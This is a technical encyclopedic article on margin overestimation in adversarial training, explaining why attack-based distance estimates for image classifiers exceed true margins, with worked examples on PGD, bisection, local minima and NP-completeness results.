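# Margin overestimation in adversarial training: why estimated distances to the decision boundary exceed the true minimum

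## Margins, attacks and why the error runs one way

Margin overestimation is an error in measuring how well a classifier withstands small changes to its input. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its margin at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a neural network of ordinary size, so researchers estimate it with an adversarial attack, an algorithm that searches near the input for a point that the network classifies differently. They use the distance to that point as the estimate. No such point can be closer than the nearest one, so the estimate can be too large but never too small. The error carries over into adversarial training, which trains a network on the points that attacks find and in some versions uses the estimated margin to decide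 how to treat each training example.

Distances to the decision boundary are short. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.78% of the images correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero when an attack could shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

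### Scores, the decision boundary and the true margin

Let x be the input, written as a list of n numbers. For a CIFAR-10 image n is 3,072: three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier turns x into one score per class, f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the quantity

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x)

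is positive where the classifier is right and negative where it is wrong. The points where m(x) = 0 form the decision boundary of class y. The true margin of a correctly classified input is the size of the smallest perturbation δ that takes it to the wrong side:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that x + δ is misclassified.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition and counts ties as errors, which ensures that a minimum exists. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) also requires x + δ to be a valid input, which for images means that every colour value stays between 0 and 1.

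The bars ‖·‖ stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a vector. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. A perturbation that shifts every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. A margin is therefore defined only for a given norm, and the nearest boundary point in ℓ2 usually differs from the nearest in ℓ∞.

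### Where a formula gives the margin exactly

A linear classifier with two classes has a single score, wᵀx + b, whose sign decides the class. Adding δ to the input changes the score by wᵀδ. Hölder's inequality limits that change: |wᵀδ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and the q-norm is known as the dual of the p-norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. To reach the boundary the perturbation must cancel the whole score, so its size is at least |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖_q, and some δ achieves exactly this. Hence, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sets out,

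d(x) = |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖_q.

With w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the point x = (2, 1) has a score of 10. Its ℓ2 margin is 10/5 = 2, and the nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6). Its ℓ∞ margin is 10/7, about 1.43, and the nearest boundary point is (4/7, −3/7).

For several classes, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) computes the same kind of distance for every rival class, dividing the gap in scores by the norm of the difference in weights, and takes the smallest. The closest rival need not be the class with the second-highest score. A rival that trails by 2 points with a weight difference of norm 1 is at distance 2, while one that trails by 3 points with a weight difference of norm 3 is at distance 1.

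The distance formula for linear classifiers does not apply to neural networks, whose decision boundaries are not linear. Replacing the weights with gradients gives the distance to a linear approximation of the boundary, which is close to the true distance only if the approximation is accurate. Croce and Hein describe finding the exact distance as a non-convex problem that is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Exact methods exist for some types of network, but they require too much computation for large, normally trained ones.

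The quantity m(x) is also called the margin, but here it is called the logit margin, since class scores are usually known as logits. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the logit margin, measured at the network's output, from the true margin, measured in input space. Multiplying every score by ten makes the logit margin ten times larger but leaves every prediction, and therefore every true margin, unchanged. Even within one network, a larger logit margin does not guarantee a larger distance, because the scores may change quickly around one input and slowly around another. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, discusses how the two quantities are linked. If m changes by at most L per unit of distance, the true margin is at least m(x)/L, though using this bound requires knowing L.

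### Attacks and adversarial training

A fixed-radius attack starts from a chosen perturbation radius ε and looks for any misclassified point within it. The standard example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In its ℓ∞ form it repeats the step

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)) ),

where L is the training loss, a number that rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then trims any coordinate whose total change exceeds ε. Users of PGD often start it from several random points inside the ball of radius ε. A single step of size ε from x itself is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.

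Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the core of adversarial training. They pose training as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked inputs correctly. In practice each training step runs PGD on a batch of examples and then performs an ordinary gradient update on the perturbed versions.

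PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, although the final points lay far apart. They still allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The experiment is good evidence that first-order methods, which use only gradients, reach similar losses inside a ball of fixed radius, but it is only indirect evidence about distance. PGD may find a high-loss point near the edge of the ball even when there is a misclassified point much closer to the centre.

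A minimum-norm attack fixes no radius and tries to minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the condition that x + δ is a valid, misclassified input. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) adopt this formulation in *Adversarial Frontiers*. A PGD success at radius ε establishes only that some misclassified point lies within ε, and each further radius of interest requires another run. Croce and Hein point out that a single run of a minimum-norm attack covers every radius.

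### The upper-bound inequality

Suppose an attack returns a perturbation δ̂ and one further evaluation of the network confirms that x + δ̂ is misclassified. Its size, d̂(x) = ‖δ̂‖, is the estimated margin. The true margin is the minimum size over all perturbations that cause a misclassification, and δ̂ is one of those perturbations. A minimum cannot exceed any member of the set over which one takes it, so

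d(x) ≤ d̂(x).

The overestimate, d̂(x) − d(x), is therefore zero or positive for every input. The proof requires no assumptions about the network's smoothness or the quality of the attack, so it cannot be used to estimate how large the overestimate is.

Using random noise as an attack gives a valid upper bound on the margin, but the bound can be dozens of times too high. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove that for a linear classifier, noise in a random direction must be longer than the ℓ2 margin by a factor of order √n to change the label with a given small probability, where n is the input dimension. They extend the result to classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the data. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55.

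The inequality holds only for the network the point was checked on and the norm used to measure its distance, and training can break these conditions. Xu and colleagues replaced the batch normalisation layers in one experiment because networks with such layers have different decision boundaries in training and in evaluation, so a point that fools the network in one mode may not fool it in the other. Similarly, the weights change during training, so a distance stored from an earlier pass through the data bounds only the earlier network's margin. An attack that finds no adversarial point gives no upper bound, because it could have failed due to a large margin or a poor search.

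### Averages, comparisons and further attacks

An estimated margin is never smaller than the true margin, so the errors do not cancel over many measurements the way errors in both directions tend to. The average estimated margin exceeds the average true margin by the average overestimate. A larger test set reduces the statistical uncertainty but not this bias.

Overestimation can also make comparisons between margins wrong. Two inputs with true margins of 0.4 and 0.5 may receive estimates of 0.7 and 0.5, which reverses their order even though neither estimate is below the true margin. Comparisons between groups of inputs can fail in the same way. In *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, Dooley (2022) asks whether image classifiers are easier to attack on some classes of people than on others, and treats the distances found by attacks only as upper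 bounds. Because a difference between upper bounds does not establish a difference between the true margins, he also measures lower bounds by a separate method.

If several attacks succeed on the same input, the smallest of their distances is the best available estimate of the margin. Running more attacks can improve this estimate, since another attack can lower the minimum but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues call the result over a whole pool of attacks the attack frontier. The frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool, so if they all miss the same nearby point, the frontier misses it too.

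When two attacks find different distances for the same image, the larger distance must be an overestimate, even if the true margin is unknown. In 2015 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their attack, DeepFool, with an earlier optimisation method on a small network for handwritten digits. The earlier method found perturbations that averaged 0.25 of the image's ℓ2 norm, while DeepFool's averaged 0.20, so the earlier average was too high by at least 0.05. DeepFool's figure is also an upper bound, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

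### The same error as robust accuracy

Most published evaluations report robust accuracy rather than distances. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack at one radius, ε. In terms of margins, the true robust accuracy is the share of inputs with d(x) > ε, and the measured one is the share with d̂(x) > ε, where d̂ is infinite if the attack found nothing. Since d̂ is never smaller than d, the measured share is never smaller than the true one. Salvatore and colleagues measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the public leaderboard RobustBench, and acknowledge that the true figure could be lower if a stronger attack exists. The measurement is certain to be exact only when it is 0%, as it is for the ordinary network, because the true figure can't be lower.

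Overestimating an input's margin changes the robust accuracy measured at radius ε only when ε falls between the true margin and the estimate. At ε = 8/255, an input with a true margin of 5/255 and an estimate of 11/255 counts as robust when it is not. An input with a true margin of 3/255 and an estimate of 7/255 correctly counts as not robust, although the estimate is more than double the true margin. An attack can therefore estimate robust accuracy well at 8/255 but estimate margins poorly for the same images, which matters for any training method that uses the distances themselves.

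Plotting robust accuracy against ε shows the distribution of estimated margins, which robust accuracy at a single ε does not. The area under the measured curve equals the average estimated margin, provided that misclassified inputs count as having zero margin and the attack succeeds on every other input at some ε. The area between the measured curve and the true one is the average overestimate.

The inner maximisation of adversarial training has a matching bias. PGD returns the loss at one point in the allowed ball, so the loss that training minimises is at most the worst-case loss over the ball, which the min-max problem specifies.

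### Numbers that the inequality does not cover

The distance from an input to a point that the network is confirmed to misclassify can overestimate the margin but cannot underestimate it. Several common proxies for the margin are not distances of this kind, and they can err in either direction.

First-order estimates divide the logit margin by the norm of its gradient at the input, which treats the network as linear and can make the estimate too large or too small. Suppose that after moving a distance δ along a single input coordinate, the logit margin is 1 − δ − 2δ². Extrapolating from the initial slope puts the boundary at distance 1, but the true margin is ½ because the decline steepens. If the logit margin is instead 1 − 2δ + ¾δ², the estimate is ½ and the true margin is ⅔, because the decline flattens. Ding and colleagues judged that such local information often fails to give an accurate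 margin.

Logit margins are not distances, for the reasons given above, but step counts are more closely related to distance. Some training methods record how many PGD steps it takes to change the predicted class and treat a high count as a sign of a large margin. If PGD starts at the input itself and succeeds after k steps of size α, the true ℓ∞ margin is at most kα. If PGD runs out of steps, the method records the maximum count, and the true margin may be far larger than that count times α. Xu and colleagues regard both step counts and logit margins as poor approximations for judging which examples are vulnerable.

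Using a single radius for a whole dataset raises a similar problem. To estimate distances with the fast gradient sign method, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest ε at which it fooled the network on 90% of the images. The method found no misclassified point for the other 10%, so ε did not give an upper bound on their margins.

Ding and colleagues replace the highest score among the incorrect classes with a smooth function of all those scores that is never lower than the highest one. The smoothed boundary is therefore no farther from the input than the real one, and a search that stops on it may stop at a point that the network still classifies correctly. The recorded distance then combines two errors of opposite sign, because the smoothed boundary is too close and the search may have gone too far.

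Ding and colleagues' method, MMA training, needs the shortest successful perturbation for each example. They acknowledged that finding it means solving a non-convex problem, with no guarantee in practice of reaching the optimum, and that earlier adversarial training, including that of Mądry and colleagues, has the same problem. To support their method, they tracked the margins of 500 training images and reported that the margins grew during training. They measured those margins with a 1,000-step minimum-norm attack, which is also not guaranteed to find the minimum, so the reported distances are themselves estimates.

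## How a gradient search ends at a farther boundary point

How far an estimated margin exceeds the true one depends on the search. Suppose an attack on the input x returns the perturbation δ̂. Let t be the distance at which the prediction first changes on the straight line from x to x + δ̂. From that crossing, slide along the decision boundary for as long as the distance to x keeps falling. The slide ends at a locally nearest boundary point, whose distance from x is ℓ. The overestimate, taken as a ratio, then splits into three factors:

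d̂/d = (‖δ̂‖/t) · (t/ℓ) · (ℓ/d).

Each factor is at least 1. The ratio ‖δ̂‖/t measures how far the attack went past the boundary, t/ℓ measures the error in its direction, and ℓ/d is above 1 when a closer boundary point exists elsewhere. A line search removes most overshoot with little computation, and more steps can often correct the direction, but neither helps much once the attack has gone to the wrong part of the boundary.

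### Stopping past the boundary

PGD tends to return a point near the edge of its ball because the loss usually keeps rising after the prediction has changed.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, give an example from a network that tells ships from planes in CIFAR-10. Its inputs are 200 numbers computed from each image rather than the image's pixels. For one ship, they minimised the loss for the label "plane" within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and reached a point 0.494 away. A direct search for the nearest boundary point found one at 0.178. The two directions differed by only 12.7 degrees, which on a flat boundary would lengthen the distance by about 2.5%. Nearly all of the excess therefore came from overshooting the boundary, and the line to the farther point did cross it much earlier.

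Attacks without a fixed radius can overshoot too, because they often stop at the first misclassified point they land on. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, tested this for DeepFool by shrinking its perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. If a perturbation is minimal, any shrinking restores the correct label. DeepFool's perturbations mostly kept fooling the network until they were shrunk to about 0.9 of their original length, so they had overshot by roughly 11%.

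The usual remedy is bisection. The algorithm tests the midpoint between x and the misclassified point, keeps the half whose ends have different predictions, and repeats. Ten halvings locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the original distance, without computing a gradient.

Bisection finds a boundary crossing, but not always the first one. Suppose that on a line of length 1 the network misclassifies points between 0.30 and 0.45 and again beyond 0.90. The midpoint, 0.50, is classified correctly, so bisection discards the nearer half and converges to 0.90, three times as far as the first crossing. Lines can leave a class and re-enter it. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary joined pairs of correctly classified test images of ships with straight lines, 11% of the lines left the "ship" region on the way. Those lines were much longer than a typical perturbation, so the 11% figure does not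 measure how often bisection misses the first crossing in an attack.

### A direction off the normal

If the boundary is flat, the logit margin falls fastest along the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. Along a direction at angle θ to the normal it falls only cos θ times as fast, so in ℓ2 the search crosses at a distance of

d / cos θ.

If the search direction is 10 degrees off the normal to the boundary, the estimated distance is 1.5% larger than the margin. At 30 degrees it is 15% larger, and at 60 degrees it is twice the margin. A random direction in n dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√n with the normal, so random noise overestimates the margin by a factor of order √n.

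In ℓ∞ the angle is less informative, because the best perturbation moves every coordinate by the same amount and only the signs matter. Let w be the gradient of the logit margin near a flat boundary. Moving every coordinate by s in the right direction lowers the logit margin by s‖w‖₁. Now suppose the search has the wrong sign on coordinates that carry a fraction q of the total absolute weight ‖w‖₁. Those coordinates raise the logit margin by qs‖w‖₁ while the others lower it by (1 − q)s‖w‖₁, so the crossing comes at

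d / (1 − 2q).

With q = 0.1 the estimate is 1.25 times the margin, and with q = 0.25 it is twice the margin. At q = 0.5 the search never crosses the boundary. Leaving a coordinate unmoved reduces progress toward the boundary half as much as moving it the wrong way. If a fraction u of the weight stays unmoved and all other signs are right, the search crosses at d/(1 − u).

An attack that finds the exact margin in one norm can still overestimate the margin in another. In the earlier linear example, with w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), reaching the nearest boundary point in ℓ2 requires changing the coordinates by 1.2 and 1.6. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1.6, which is 12% larger than the ℓ∞ margin of 10/7.

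For a network, the direction is wrong mainly because the search computes the gradient at the input, while the relevant normal is at the boundary, and the gradient of a nonlinear network changes direction between the two. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary measured the angle between the initial gradient direction and the direction to the closest boundary point they could find. The angle tended to grow with the distance to the boundary, as expected if the gradient turns along the way. Even so, the distances found by searching along the initial gradient direction averaged only 1.06 times the distances to their closest points. For 7% of the images, however, the line left the set of valid images before it reached a boundary.

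The flat-boundary formulas can also underestimate the distance a search finds. Suppose the misclassified region is a disc of radius 0.25 whose nearest point is at distance 1 from the input. A line from the input hits the disc only if it is within 11.5 degrees of the line to the disc's centre. For a search direction 20 degrees off, the formula d/cos θ gives 1.06, but the search misses the disc and stops at whatever boundary lies behind it, or finds none.

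### Too few steps

With several classes, the initial gradient can point toward the boundary with a class that isn't the closest. Take a linear classifier with two input coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and three classes. The correct class's score exceeds class A's by 4 − 4x₁ and class B's by 1 − 0.5x₂, and the input is (0, 0). Class B has the second-highest score at this input, but the boundary with B is the line x₂ = 2, at distance 2, while the boundary with A is the line x₁ = 1, at distance 1.

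PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In this example it equals

L = log(1 + e^(4x₁ − 4) + e^(0.5x₂ − 1)).

The gradient at the origin is proportional to (4e⁻⁴, 0.5e⁻¹), or about (0.073, 0.184), so its direction is (0.37, 0.93). It points mostly towards B because the exponentials give A only about one-twentieth of B's weight, which more than offsets A's score changing eight times as fast. One step followed by a line search crosses the boundary with B at a distance of 2.15, although the true margin is 1. The boundary with B is twice as far away as the boundary with A, which accounts for a factor of 2, and the tilt away from B's normal accounts for the remaining factor of 1.08.

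More steps correct this error because, as x₁ grows, A's exponential term grows much faster than B's and the gradient turns towards A. The distances below come from PGD with ℓ2 steps of length 0.5 in a ball of radius 2, with a line search from the origin through the current point.

| PGD steps | Estimated margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.02 |
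| To convergence | 1.00 |

The second step does not improve the estimate, so an attack that stopped as soon as progress stalled would have stopped too early. The estimate also depends on the search radius. If PGD runs to convergence in a ball of radius 0.5, it finds no misclassified point, and extending its direction outwards gives an estimate of 1.10. B still contributes substantially to the loss inside this small ball, which tilts the best direction away from A. MMA training also extends the attack direction outwards when its initial PGD attack fails.

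Changing the loss function does not always change the search. Ding and colleagues prove that the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is a positive multiple of the gradient of their smoothed logit margin. PGD uses only the gradient's direction, so both losses lead to the same perturbation. The choice of norm can matter more. In ℓ∞, PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient, which are (+, +) in this example, and a single step plus a line search crosses the boundary at x₁ = 1, exactly at the ℓ∞ margin.

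The example is harder for a search that minimizes the logit margin itself. Among the other classes, only the one with the largest logit affects the margin. That class is B at the start, so the search moves straight to (0, 2). In a ball of radius 2, the search stays there because every nearby point in the ball has a larger logit margin, and it returns a distance of 2.00 no matter how many steps it takes.

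Running the attack separately against each rival class avoids the problem in this case, because the run against A returns a distance of 1 and the attack keeps the smaller distance. Scionis and colleagues describe such targeted runs as a way to guide the search, since any misclassification found along the way still counts. The computation grows with the number of classes, from nine runs per image for CIFAR-10 to 999 for a problem with a thousand classes.

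### Local minima

Targeted runs do not help when there is only one rival and the logit margin rises before it falls. Networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) and so have a bend at z = 0, can produce this shape with a single unit. Let the input be one number and the logit margin be

g(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 2.5 · max(0, x − 0.4).

Suppose the decision boundary is where a function g(x) equals zero. The function rises with slope 0.5 up to x = 0.4, then falls with slope −2, and its zeros are at x = −2 and x = 1. The input x = 0 has a true margin of 1, but g decreases to the left of it, so a search that keeps lowering g ends at −2 and estimates the margin as 2, twice its true value. Smaller steps and longer runs give the same estimate, and a line search cannot improve it because −2 is exactly on the boundary.

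Random starts can help PGD find the boundary at 1. If PGD starts at a uniformly random point in [−2, 2], it moves right whenever the start is above 0.4, which happens 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of five runs moves right is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If all the starts lie within 0.3 of the input, PGD never reaches the boundary at 1.

More generally, if a share p of starts leads to the nearest boundary point, N independent starts find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Reaching 95% takes six starts when p = 0.4, about 300 when p = 0.01 and about 3,000 when p = 0.001. In high dimensions, p can be tiny. Suppose the input has 3,072 coordinates, as a CIFAR-10 image does, but g depends only on the first. If starts are drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius 2, their first coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.036. A start beyond 0.4 would be 11 standard deviations from the mean,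 so in practice every start leads to the farther boundary point.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, found local minima of this kind in a network with three layers of 24 units each, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. For ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they used an exact solver to find the nearest point the network would give that label, then compared it with the point found by a gradient-based attack. The attack came fairly close on average, but in many cases the nearest point was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had at first moved away from the nearest point for most target labels.

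Carlini and colleagues also tried different starting points. Gradient descent converged to the solver's answer when it started a small step from the image towards that answer, but starting after random steps did not significantly improve its results. Gradient descent could thus reach the nearest point from close to the image, but random steps rarely went the right way, plausibly because images have so many dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a uniformly random start in an ℓ∞ ball typically moves only about 2% of ε towards any particular corner, averaged over the pixels.

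When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for many others on the same image, so running it against every class is a weaker safeguard than the same number of independent runs would be.

For the same reason, agreement between algorithms is weak evidence that they have found the nearest boundary point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary solved their minimum-distance problem with several optimisation packages, which almost always converged to the same point. For fewer than 5% of images, one type of algorithm found a closer point than the others. This suggests that bad local minima were uncommon in their network, but they describe starting the search at the data point itself, so the algorithms may have converged to the same local minimum. In the one-dimensional example, every descent method that starts at 0 ends at −2.

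### The condition for a locally nearest point

A boundary point x̂ can be tested without knowing the true margin. In ℓ2, if x̂ is locally nearest to x and the logit margin m is differentiable there with a nonzero gradient, the displacement must be parallel to the boundary's normal:

x̂ − x = −c · ∇m(x̂) for some c > 0.

If the displacement x̂ − x had a component along the boundary, sliding x̂ slightly in the opposite direction would shorten the distance. One can check for such a component by computing the cosine of the angle between x̂ − x and −∇m(x̂), which should be 1 if there is none.

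The condition Xu and colleagues prove for ℓ∞ is that the gradient must have the opposite sign to the displacement on every coordinate that has moved by the full distance, and must be zero on every other coordinate. A coordinate that has moved less than the full distance can move slightly without increasing the ℓ∞ distance, so if its gradient were not zero, moving it would lower the logit margin and allow all the others to move less.

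Attacks often fail to find even a locally minimal perturbation, which would be parallel to the boundary's normal at the point where it reaches the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shortened DeepFool's perturbations to end on the boundary and measured their cosines with the normal there. The values did not cluster around 1, which means many of the perturbations were not locally minimal.

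Xu and colleagues used relaxed versions of the conditions to check Croce and Hein's minimum-norm attack. In ℓ2, they accepted a point if its logit margin was within 0.1 of zero and its cosine was above 0.8. The attack found such a point for over 90% of correctly classified inputs. But a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, and on a flat boundary a point at that angle is 1.25 times as far away as the nearest one.

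In ℓ∞, Xu and colleagues accepted a boundary point if the gradient had the right sign on more than 90% of the fully moved coordinates and was below 0.1 in size on more than 80% of the others. After 100 iterations, the search had found a boundary point that met both conditions for about 85% of correctly classified points. After 20 iterations, the second condition almost always failed. They dropped it during training because meeting it took too many iterations.

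Even passing the first-order test exactly does not prove that x̂ is the nearest boundary point. In the ReLU example, both boundary points, −2 and 1, are locally nearest. The first-order condition can even hold at the farthest point. Suppose a network classifies correctly inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and wrongly outside it, and the input is (0.5, 0). The nearest boundary point is (1, 0), at distance 0.5, and the farthest is (−1, 0), at distance 1.5. The cosine between the displacement and the normal is 1 at both points. A curvature test would rule out (−1, 0), since neighbouring boundary points are closer to the input. In the ReLU example, however, no test limited to the neighbourhood of −2 can detect the boundary at 1.

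### The NP-completeness result

Proving that a boundary point is the nearest requires showing that no point closer to the input is misclassified. Complexity theory studies how the work needed for such problems grows with their size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other NP problem can be translated into it efficiently. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

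Katz and colleagues presented an exact solver for ReLU networks in *Reluplex* (2017) and gave the original argument that checking these networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input that satisfies given linear constraints leads to an output that satisfies others. Sälzer and Lange pointed out flaws in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). One was that the evidence for a "yes" answer consisted of real numbers with no bound on their written length. They saw no reason to doubt the claim itself, and they repaired the proof.

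Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an attack on a ReLU classifier can succeed, that is, whether some point within ℓ∞ distance ε of an input x has a different label from x. They assume that inputs have a fixed number of digits, as digital images do, which avoids the complications of real-valued inputs. The result also holds for other ℓp norms and for attacks that aim for a particular wrong label.

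Membership in NP is the easy half of the proof, because anyone can check a proposed adversarial example by measuring its distance and running the network on it. For the other half, Marro and Lombardi translate 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into an attack. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

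The translation uses one input coordinate per variable. Every coordinate of the starting input is ½ and ε is also ½, so the perturbed input can be any point whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. A coordinate above ½ stands for "true" and any other value for "false", so (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) means that a and c are true and b is false.

The difference between two ReLU units, suitably scaled, gives a step function that outputs 1 above ½ and 0 otherwise. Combining these step functions with sums gives "and", "or" and "not". Marro and Lombardi use them to build a network that outputs class 1 if the point differs from the starting input and the true and false values it encodes satisfy the formula, and class 0 otherwise. The starting input gets class 0, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution. An efficient attack that never missed an adversarial example would therefore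 solve 3-SAT efficiently.

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time attack can return the true margin for every ReLU network and input. Under the same assumption, the 3-SAT construction also rules out a polynomial-time attack whose estimate is guaranteed to be within, say, 100 times the true margin. When the formula has a solution, the nearest adversarial example is one step of the number format from the starting input, and when it has none, the cube contains no adversarial example. Such an attack would therefore have to find an adversarial example whenever the formula has a solution, which would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

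Deciding whether a ball around an input contains no adversarial example is coNP-complete, so some true lower bounds on the margin probably have no short proof.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show that the checking problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a reduction from 3-SAT that encodes all the variables as base-4 digits of a single input number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. Among such inputs, the network outputs zero exactly for those that encode a satisfying assignment.

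The bend in the ReLU function matters. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that the problem reduces to linear programming if every unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged, and linear programming has polynomial-time algorithms.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem covers all ReLU networks, including ones built by hand to encode logical formulas. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without regard to how likely such networks are to arise in practice. They explain that a result about typical networks would need assumptions about the training data, and that such proofs are very difficult except in special cases. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often an attack fails on a trained network or by how much.

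Marro and Lombardi still think the result is relevant to practice, since networks can learn functions as complicated as Boolean formulas. But when they measured small trained networks, the best result from a pool of seven attacks exceeded the true margin by only a few per cent on average. Trained networks can therefore be much easier to attack than the worst case, which is a reason for caution about their argument.

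NP-completeness does not explain any particular local minimum either. Gradient descent fails on the one-dimensional ReLU example, even though finding the exact answer takes two lines of arithmetic. There is one boundary point at −2, where the single ReLU unit is off, and another at 1, where it is on. The answer is the one closer to the input.

In principle, the same method works for any ReLU network. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and linear programming can find the nearest ℓ∞ boundary point in the region of inputs that produces that on/off combination. A network with k units has up to 2^k combinations. Carlini and colleagues' network has 72 hidden units, which gives up to about 5 × 10²¹ combinations. That is too many to try one by one, so exact solvers depend on ruling out large groups at once.

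Marro and Lombardi also prove that finding weights that make a ReLU classifier robust within ε, even at a single input, is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ. This class contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could get instant answers to NP problems, and theorists conjecture that it is strictly larger than NP. If so, training a robust network would remain hard in the worst case even with an attack that always found the true margin.

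In practice, exact search is harder on some networks than on others of the same size. Carlini and colleagues ran their solver on 90 combinations of image and target label in ℓ∞, for an ordinarily trained network and for one of the same architecture trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. The solver finished within the time limit on 38 combinations for the ordinary network and 81 for the adversarially trained one. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained network relied less on the nonlinearity of its ReLU units, so they counted how many units switched on or off between each image and its adversarial example. The counts did not differ significantly between the two networks, and the researchers did not determine the cause.

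## What the main attack algorithms return

The attacks that researchers use to estimate margins all take a network with computable gradients, an input x, its correct class y and a norm. Each returns a perturbation that moves x across the decision boundary if the attack succeeds. The attacks choose the perturbation's direction and length differently, so their margin estimates have different errors.

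A two-class example with two input coordinates makes the differences concrete. Let the input be (0, 0) and the logit margin be

m(x₁, x₂) = 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ − x₂².

The nearest boundary point is (0.538, 0.583), so the true ℓ2 margin is 0.794. Because the boundary is curved, the direction in which m falls fastest at the input is 21 degrees from the direction to that point. This example is too small to show which attack works best on images, but readers can check every step by hand.

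### AN-PGD

Ding and colleagues built AN-PGD, short for Adaptive Norm PGD, for MMA training. It takes an initial radius ε_init and a maximum length ε_max, and works as follows:

1. Run PGD at radius ε_init to get a perturbation δ₁.
2. Keep only its direction, u = δ₁/‖δ₁‖.
3. If the network misclassifies x + δ₁, bisect along u between 0 and ‖δ₁‖. If not, bisect between ‖δ₁‖ and ε_max.
4. Return ηu, where η is the length at which the bisection found the boundary.

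Bisection removes the overshoot unless it misses an earlier boundary crossing on the same line. It does not change u, the direction PGD found, so any error in u stays in the estimate. If the network still classifies the point at ε_max correctly, bisection has no change of class to locate, and the result is not an upper bound on the margin.

In the example, one PGD step followed by bisection gives a distance of 0.832, which is 4.9% too high. Running PGD to convergence gives 0.800 in a ball of radius 0.5 and 0.831 in a ball of radius 2. The result for the larger ball is hardly better than that of a single step because the point of highest loss moves around the edge of the ball as the ball grows.

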